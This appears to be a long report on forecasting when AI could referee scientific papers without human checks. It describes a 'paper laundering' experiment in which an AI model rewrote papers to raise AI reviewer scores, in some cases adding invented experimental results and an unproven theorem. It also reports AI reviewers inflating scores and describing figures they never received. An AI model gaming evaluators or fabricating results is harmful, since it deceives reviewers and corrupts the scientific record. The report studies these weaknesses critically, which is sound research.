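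To measure variety, Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. They began with all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and used a detector's labels to identify those written entirely by AI. These AI reviews had an average similarity of 0.486 across different papers, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 21 subject areas and grew when they compared only criticisms and questions.

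The effect was larger when GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers. The models' reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews. For criticisms and questions alone, the figures were 0.835 and 0.658. The models also reused stock questions. One phrase about how a method handles something appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of the sampled ICLR reviews.

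These reviews all came from one fixed prompt, which probably made them more alike than they would be in ordinary use. The measure also captures wording better than opinion, so reviews with similar wording could still raise different objections. But when scientists compared individual criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers also overlapped much more than human reviewers did.

Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI review can be gamed, using a method they call paper laundering. They gave an AI model a paper's source text and an AI review of it, and told the model to rewrite the paper to get a higher score. The model ran no new experiments, and nobody checked the result. This cost about $0.25 a paper. Across all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

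Most of the changes were to style. In an average paper, the rewriting added 52 cautious words such as "may" and removed 29. It also added about 34 emphatic words such as "robust" and removed 23. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One had gained an experiment with invented results, and another a new theorem without a proof. An AI reviewer that rewards such additions gives authors a reason to commit fraud.

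The test did not check whether human reviewers would also score the rewritten papers higher. They might have, and some of the papers may really have become clearer. When Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review a draft of their paper, its review included this objection.

Finally, they checked how well reviewers' scores predicted ICLR's decisions. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

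| Papers compared | Human scores | AI scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind (8,015 papers) | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two of each kind (1,850 papers) | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

The gap between human and AI-written reviews, 0.822 against 0.710, overstates the difference. Most ICLR reviews were human, so the human average usually included more scores and was less noisy. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.05. The area chairs who made the decisions had also read these reviews, and they may have discounted the ones that looked AI-written. The result shows that human scores were more closely related to the decisions, but it doesn't show that human reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

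### Why shared errors matter more than the error rate

Imagine 1,000 good papers, each submitted to up to three journals. With human reviewers, each journal wrongly rejects 20% of the ones it receives, and the journals' mistakes are independent. After three attempts, only 8 papers (1,000 × 0.2³) remain unpublished. Now suppose all three journals use the same AI, which wrongly rejects only 10%. If it makes the same mistakes each time, all three reject the same 100 papers.

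The AI makes half as many errors but loses more than 12 times as many good papers, because shared errors can keep good work out altogether, while independent errors mostly delay it. The gap would be smaller in practice, since human errors aren't fully independent and AI errors aren't identical. The average error rate, which most tests report, doesn't show this problem.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ with each other, k reviewers are as informative as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2.

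Using models from different companies doesn't rule out shared bias. In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers. GPT-5.1 correlated with human reviewers at 0.26 and Claude at 0.12, so the quality that people agree on would explain a correlation of about 0.22 between the models (0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14). More than half of the models' agreement comes from something else, although the sample is too small to give a precise figure. That could be a real strength that people overlook or a bias that the models share.

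AI reviewers also make random errors. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the steadiest model tested gave the same score in all ten attempts for only 56.5% of papers. A journal can cheaply reduce this noise by averaging many runs of the model, but averaging does not reduce any shared bias.

Shared errors also make gaming easier. A trick that fools one AI reviewer may work at every journal that uses a similar model, whereas an author who learns what one human referee likes can't use it on the next. If an AI is wrong on 5% of papers in a trial but authors' tricks later raise that to 10%, the editor's check goes from having almost no value to correcting a net 2.2 verdicts per 100. A journal would therefore need to test readiness with papers whose authors know that an AI will judge them and have tried to exploit it.

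A human check protects against shared errors only if the human works independently of the AI. At ICML 2026, 22.5% of survey respondents who were banned from using AI told Dudík that they had used it anyway. Tecnoandroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* describes two Italian researchers who received two identical reviews of one paper, presumably because both referees had used the same AI. The editor discarded the reviews and looked for new referees. If the checker consults the model being checked, the journal gets almost none of the check's benefit.

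### Replies to the case for keeping people

Human review is also noisy and gamed. The NeurIPS experiments showed that another committee might have rejected half of the accepted papers, and some researchers have formed rings to approve each other's papers. Baumann and colleagues accept this, but answer that human errors come from many different people and partly cancel out. I find their point about variety persuasive, but it doesn't justify every human check, because a tired referee who misses most errors adds some independence but also a lot of noise.

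In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman argues that resistance to gaming is the wrong thing to require of AI review, because authors will game any automated rule that affects which papers get attention. She wants designers of AI review tools to state what they assume about good science and which side effects they accept. She also separates checks for fake citations or plagiarism, which are fairly uncontroversial, from attempts to detect good research by signs such as statistical significance. On this view, a journal could drop the human check for fake citations and plagiarism first.

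In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder, an area chair at NeurIPS, makes a similar division. Wilder thinks AI is now better than the average conference review at judging whether a paper is sound. But Wilder doesn't expect better models to make AI's taste less uniform, and values the randomness of human review because it gives unusual ideas a chance. Wilder proposes that AI certify papers as sound, and that researchers then choose among many AI recommendation systems, each trained on a different person's taste. That would keep much of the variety without a human referee for every paper.

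Progress in AI doesn't guarantee that AI reviewers will become harder to game. The models that Baumann and colleagues tested are already old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but authors will have the newer models too. GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.1 at rewriting papers to raise their scores, whichever model did the reviewing.

### What institutions allow

Conferences differ in how much AI help they allow reviewers. Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 as allowing AI in review writing, while NeurIPS 2025 banned it for the main reviewing tasks. ICML 2026 offered one policy that banned AI and another that allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish reviews. AAAI-26 supplied its own AI reviews but left scores and decisions to people.

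Two conferences ran experiments in 2026 that could inform later rules. NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and area chairs then judged the reviews without knowing which group each came from. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, showed authors AI reviews only after they had answered the human ones, and asked how accurate the AI reviews were. Neither experiment let an AI make decisions, so neither can show that AI is ready to do so without a human check.

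The medical journal NEJM AI has gone further in speeding up review. Its fast track combines human and AI review to assess selected papers within seven days, according to the peer-review newsletter Scalene (2025). Isaac Kohane, the journal's editor-in-chief, predicts in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that AI will write better reviews than most current reviewers. His forecast is about the quality of reviews, and the fast track still involves people.

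Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, came closer to removing the human check. AI systems reviewed the submissions first, and human experts then assessed the leading ones. If no person looked at the rest, those papers were rejected without human oversight. But the conference was an experiment with little at stake for authors, so it is weak evidence about what an established journal would do.

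Research funders have mostly been stricter. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, and the National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals to unapproved AI tools. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, barred its assessors from using generative AI in 2024. According to Scalene, it has since given researchers data on nearly 2,000 applications to test whether AI can predict reviewers' scores and funding recommendations.

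The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems for uses it lists as "high-risk". These include marking students' work, such as essays, when the grade counts as their result, deciding university admissions and screening job applicants. Judging manuscripts and research grants isn't listed, so the requirement probably doesn't cover ordinary peer review. Where the Act does require oversight, people must be able to understand, override and stop the system, but they don't have to approve every verdict. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

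### Which rules better evidence could change

Some of these rules should loosen if AI does well in sound tests, because a conference that bans AI for making mistakes, missing what people notice or being easy to fool would then have little reason to keep the ban. Baumann and colleagues propose that venues first test a system against deliberate manipulation, show that it raises few false alarms, and publish its prompts and model versions. They cite false-alarm rates as high as 35% for current error-checking tools. A forecaster can follow the results of such tests and adjust the expected adoption date.

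Other rules depend on who is responsible for the verdict. The ICMJE's guidance makes people responsible for what a journal publishes, and a more accurate AI still can't be held to account. Baumann and colleagues think that even an AI that passed both of their tests would need researchers' agreement before it could legitimately shape the direction of their field. These rules can delay adoption for years after AI is ready. A forecaster should therefore look for signs that editors, publishers or legislators are changing their minds, since better test scores may not persuade them.

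Confidentiality is a separate obstacle. A secure system run by the journal would resolve many funders' worries about uploading unpublished work. It might not satisfy the JCI, where Jackson and colleagues argue that a manuscript's content could influence what even a private AI system later produces for the referee's own research.

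## Using surveys and forecasting groups

The largest surveys and panels cover much broader events than AI peer review, such as AI doing every job. A forecaster using the answers has to work out what they imply about peer review and which of the three dates they apply to.

### How forecasters gather opinions

A survey questions many people once. The best known is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they contacted researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The respondents know the technology, but only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans.

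A panel questions the same people repeatedly, so if the answers change, it is more likely because people changed their minds than because the sample changed. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered five questions about AI in science, none of them about peer review. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed their forecasts in four stages over four months.

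Prediction platforms let anyone forecast and update at any time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms, which found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some important areas. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes platforms for having only a small sample of general-interest questions. Pfau's market on peer review was an exception, but it covered only the period to the end of 2025. Manifold's question on whether AI research will be mostly autonomous by June 2027 is related, but an AI company could automate its research without any journal changing how it reviews papers.

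Astral Codex Ten suggests asking an AI forecaster instead, since the best ones now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions and will answer any question. It is still unclear how well they do on less ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?"

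A small group can build an explicit model and publish its assumptions. Readers can then identify the assumptions they disagree with, which they can't do with a survey median.

### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked about full automation in two ways and gave each question to different respondents. One asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. The other asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. They weren't:

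| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from the same project's December 2024 round, published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap had narrowed to 56 years, but the organisers still couldn't fully explain it.

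The preceding questions may be part of the reason. In the 2023 survey, people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations.

The forecasts also depended on the form in which respondents gave their answers. Half gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

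People who expect the same future might give dates decades apart depending on whether they are asked "When could AI review a paper?" or "When could AI replace a journal's referees?" Someone running a survey on peer review should give each wording to a random half of the respondents and publish both results. If the dates differ by 20 years, a three-year confidence interval around either one greatly understates the uncertainty. The interval only shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it shrinks as more people answer, even if they still disagree.

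### What LEAP's panel expects

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its closest question to a general forecast of expert work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

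The headline date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100 at all, and the dates assume that it does. To get ordinary credences, multiply by 0.8:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. (This is approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.)

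The event also counts as having happened when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists. This makes the question possible to score, but it mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out a similar problem with an earlier question, which asked how panellists would vote on the pace of progress, while the write-up presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The LEAP team corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings stood. If a panellist predicts that 30% of the panel will agree in 2030 that AI can referee papers, that could mean there is a 30% chance that nearly everyone will agree, or that the panel will almost certainly split 30–70. titotal recommends also asking for the probability directly.

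Forecasters can interpret even a precisely worded question differently. When LEAP asked in 2025 whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, people with high forecasts tended to read those words broadly, and those with low forecasts narrowly.

LEAP's fifth wave also asked about one real judgement task, forecasting itself, and when AI would beat superforecasters at it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the full report is still worth reading. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute had announced by July that AI agents were probably level with skilled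 human forecasters on ForecastBench.

LEAP's experts have underestimated near-term progress in coding. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to think the panel's later dates are probably too late as well, at least for parity.

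### Modelling research taste separately from coding

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts much faster progress, using an explicit model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The model treats coding and "research taste" as separate abilities. A lab might have enough chips to run 100 experiments a month but only enough programmers to set up 60. AI that writes code can bring the lab up to 100 but no further. After that, progress speeds up only if the lab chooses better experiments or learns more from each one, which the project calls taste.

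The calculation divides the time until AI replaces researchers into two steps. The first ends when AI becomes an Automated Coder, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The second ends when AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. The second step is shorter if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, if its taste improves quickly, and if automated coding speeds up research a lot.

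The second step is the relevant one for peer review, because an area chair who picks papers for special presentation is also judging which ideas are worth pursuing. An AI could write flawless code without being good at judging ideas.

The dates of two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved a long way during 2026:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
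|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from faster growth in METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change was a judgement about the capability required, independent of how fast the time horizon was growing.

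Partly because nobody knows where that line is, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to a different measure in August. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The simple version of the calculation is:

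5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, very close to the April date.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a match with an estimate for May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they now think the milestone will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top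 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The direction of this update seems right, but its size is harder to trust. When a model assigns a probability under 4% to what then happens, the runs that match the outcome are its most unusual ones, and they may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of the model's errors highly preliminary. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

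### What the milestones imply for refereeing

| Milestone | Comparison in its definition | Implication for refereeing |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | AI alone against human workers, every task | Parity in every field |
| LEAP's general intelligence | AI against a 90th-percentile professional, 90% of tasks | Probably parity, unless refereeing is in the other 10% |
| Automated Coder | Losing the human programmers against losing the AI | Very little |
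| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI alone against the best human researchers alone | Probably parity in machine learning |
| AI that beats top experts | AI against top experts, virtually all tasks | Parity in nearly every field |

Every implication in the table concerns parity, meaning whether AI alone can match humans alone. A company might prefer an all-AI team to an all-human one and still get better results from a mixed team, as correspondence chess players did for years after engines had overtaken them. So even a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not show that a conference could drop its area chairs without loss of quality.

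Adoption is even further away. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Some editors would put signing off on a paper in that category.

A milestone that includes refereeing gives a minimum for parity, since AI could match referees long before it can do everything else. If m is the chance of the milestone by some year, and p is the chance of parity by then without the milestone:

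chance of parity = m + (1 − m) × p

Suppose a forecaster thinks p is 70% for choosing papers by 2039. The chance of parity is then 76% with the LEAP experts' 20% for m, and 97% with 90% for m. The two estimates for general intelligence differ by 70 points, but the resulting estimates for refereeing differ by only 21, so the forecaster should spend most of their effort on p. For nearer dates, when p is small, the general milestone matters more.

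Conditional questions are a better way to learn about the other two dates. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical developments in AI. The same format would suit questions about journals, such as "If an AI passes the parity test in 2028, how likely is it that one of the five listed venues will let an AI decide papers without human approval by 2032?"

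### Pooling several forecasts

Three people give credences of 2%, 30% and 60% that AI will match referees at choosing papers by the end of 2029. The median is 30% and the mean is 31%. A third method averages the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

- log-odds: −3.89, −0.85 and 0.41
- their mean: −1.44
- converted back: 1 / (1 + e^1.44) = 19%

Extreme answers affect the log-odds average more than the median. If the first forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 2%, the median would still be 30%, but the log-odds average would be 8%. That lower figure is reasonable if the forecaster knows of a real obstacle, but badly misleading if they misread the question. The median is safer for a big survey that people fill in quickly. Averaging log-odds makes more sense for a few careful forecasters who have explained their numbers.

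The best way to combine date forecasts is to pool the probabilities people give for the event happening by each year, then find the year when the pooled probability passes 50%. Averaging people's median years fails if even one person thinks the event will probably never happen. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves.

Averaging the curves also preserves each expert's uncertainty, which a list of medians omits. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If experts' central dates have a standard deviation of six years, and each expert's own forecast also has a standard deviation of six years, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation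 of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 years.

Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In the Metaculus contest described earlier, a team of the ten best bots tied with the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them.

### Shared evidence and selected respondents

Many forecasters shortened their timelines within days of METR's report on Anthropic. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in METR's estimate would affect all of them. By the formula used earlier for AI reviewers, six forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide as much evidence as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent forecasters.

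A practical remedy is to group forecasts by their main evidence before pooling them. If three people who rely on the METR report say 70% and one who relies on past cases of automation says 20%, the plain mean is 57.5%. Averaging within each group first, then across the two groups, gives 45%. Giving the groups equal weight is also a judgement, but one that readers can see.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Only 10% of invitees responded to the December 2024 survey, and its organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies were under-represented because those companies now publish less. In 2023 Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias in their results and found no large effect. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, probably over-represents people who expect AI to change everything soon, because they are more likely to make a career of forecasting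 it. Superforecasters have the best general records, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they and the public had underestimated recent AI progress the most.

The best people to survey also depend on which event is being forecast. People who build and test AI reviewers are well placed to forecast when AI will match human reviewers. A survey of 50 editors-in-chief and conference chairs would probably be more useful for forecasting adoption than a survey of 3,000 AI researchers, because editors and chairs will help decide when it happens.

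## How past predictions have fared

People have been predicting AI's progress since the 1950s, and enough of their deadlines have passed to look for a consistent error that forecasters could correct. One common summary of the record is that AI gains new abilities sooner than people predict but replaces workers later than they predict. If this summary is right, anyone forecasting unsupervised AI peer review should move their parity date earlier and their adoption date later, since predictions about ability are mostly about parity and predictions about replacement are mostly about adoption.

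### Early predictions of human-level AI

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. The theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, although people had posed the problem.

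Simon went further in 1965, writing that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1985 they were nowhere near that. Both predictions were about ability and both were much too early, so they are a large exception to the common summary.

In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whenever that was. Every prediction whose deadline had passed was too early, but no prediction can be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists.

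Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, a claim people still repeat. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, found that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column for a record of who was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

### Forecasts for particular tasks

Forecasts about single tasks are easier to score. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would have an even chance of doing various things. These are some of the median answers:

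| Task | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2020 | About 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | About 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

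The 2050 forecast for the Putnam mathematics competition was 25 years too late. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. But as of 2026, a forecast for 2050 can only have been proved wrong by AI succeeding early, so the tasks forecast for dates that have already passed are a fairer test. AI did two of those four tasks about three years early, one roughly on time and one late, which is much weaker evidence that researchers' forecasts tend to be too late.

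The best evidence for that comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
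| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The superforecasters had given the outcome a 2.3% chance, so their Brier score on that question was 0.95. The experts' score was 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

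The tournament's four misses, all in the same direction, are closer to one big mistake than to four independent ones, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that pace would have missed on every question.

A later group did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024 for the end of 2025. Their median was almost exactly right on open-ended machine-learning problems (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual) and very hard mathematics (40% and 40.7%). It was too high on fixing software bugs (88% and 80.9%), and too low on using a computer (60% and 72.6%) and on cybersecurity contests (62% and 82%). Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny, a mistake that has little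 to do with how fast AI was improving.

These forecasters followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. But forecasters with such short timelines were no more accurate than the others.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts for 2026

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario with many checkable figures. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on a software-bug benchmark by mid-2025, but the best real model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

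In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027, about 20 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 31 months (20 / 0.65), until late 2027.

The 65% figure is less precise than it looks. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, although about half of those predictions concerned computing power. Coding time horizons grew at 66% of the forecast pace when compared with the graph the project first published, which contained an error, and at 104% when compared with a central run of its model.

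The results for 2026 were equally mixed. The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of the year, and in November Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speedup in progress at one company. But a central run of the original model also had AI succeeding 80% of the time at tasks of about 120 hours (three working weeks), while METR's November figure for the best public models was 27 hours at only 50% success. The project's members lengthened their timelines during 2025 and cut them sharply in 2026, so anyone who corrected their forecasts using only the 2025 grade would have changed their mind within a year.

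In January, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third among the 421, published ten predictions for 2026. She gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she scored the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

AI had done three of the five easier tasks, though one was a judgement call. It had finished Pokémon games, solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and probably made a passable simple video game. It was close to making a coherent four-minute film, but nobody had documented an AI planning a child's birthday party from start to finish. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, although several people doubted it could write the paper by itself. It has since proved much better-known results. AI was still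 far from organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look reasonable, since they implied about five successes out of ten by the end of December and AI had roughly four by the middle of August. AI managed the mathematics early but not the party or the wedding, which involve dealing with many people over weeks.

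Cotra's errors the year before had been in the opposite direction. She reported in the original Planned Obsolescence post that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been mostly too high.

### Did AI overtake referees by the end of 2025?

Pfau's market split Ngo's forecast into a test of preference and a test of finding serious errors. Only models that existed by the deadline can fairly count, which rules out the most impressive results of 2026.

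The forecast probably came true on preference. Kim and colleagues generated their AI reviews in December 2025, just before the deadline. The scientists in their study rated GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the best human reviewer on nearly half of the papers, and as good as or better than the worst on nearly three-quarters. The figure for a typical reviewer should fall between these, so GPT-5.2 probably matched or beat that reviewer on more than half of the papers. The human reviewers worked for Nature and its sister journals, and ICLR's reviewers are probably easier to match.

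The reviewers at AAAI-26 were more like ICLR's. That pilot ended in November 2025, and respondents to the survey by Biswas and colleagues also favoured the AI reviews, but they knew which reviews were AI-written. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem in *AI as a peer reviewer*. They took 41 AI reviews and 77 human reviews of 40 papers submitted to a cardiology journal, rewrote them by hand in a single format, and gave them to two editors who didn't know which were which. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human ones 11.4.

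The AI reviewers in that study also predicted the journal's decision about as well as people did. They matched it on 67.5% of papers, compared with 71.9% for the majority of the human reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every AI review recommended either major revision or rejection, so an editor would have learned little from the reviews about which papers were nearly ready.

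The evidence on finding errors is weaker. No published study seems to have run Ngo's suggested test on ICLR papers before the deadline, so studies of planted errors are the nearest substitute. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* describes a test in which GPT-4, released in 2023, found 7 of 13 planted errors, about as well as human reviewers did. In another test, GPT-4 missed major problems and gave too much attention to typing errors.

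Human reviewers set a low standard. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one of nine planted errors. Most of the models in Litvak's test of 100 planted errors came out after Ngo's deadline. Gemini 3 Flash, a small, cheap model released in December 2025, found 36 of the errors, and GPT-5.4, released the following March, found 60.

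AI could also find errors that referees had missed. In December 2025, *To Err Is Human* reported that an AI checker had found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of published ICLR papers and 30.8% of NeurIPS papers. Because all of these papers had passed human review, the study could not show which errors referees catch and AI misses.

Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers still need human oversight. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human reviewer.

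A reasonable estimate is that AI had about a 90% chance of having passed the preference test by the deadline and about a 65% chance of having passed the error test. If the forecast was wrong about errors, it was probably off by only months, because by late 2026 the best models were much better than human reviewers at finding planted errors in medical trials.

The last available price in the prediction market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* was 73% in August 2025, before the market was due to settle. With credences of 90% and 65%, a share would be worth their average, about 78%, so the traders' price was sensible.

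Even a clear yes on both tests wouldn't show whether AI can choose between good papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* found that three models scored accepted ICLR 2026 papers higher than rejected ones, but only human scores distinguished the papers chosen for talks from ordinary acceptances.

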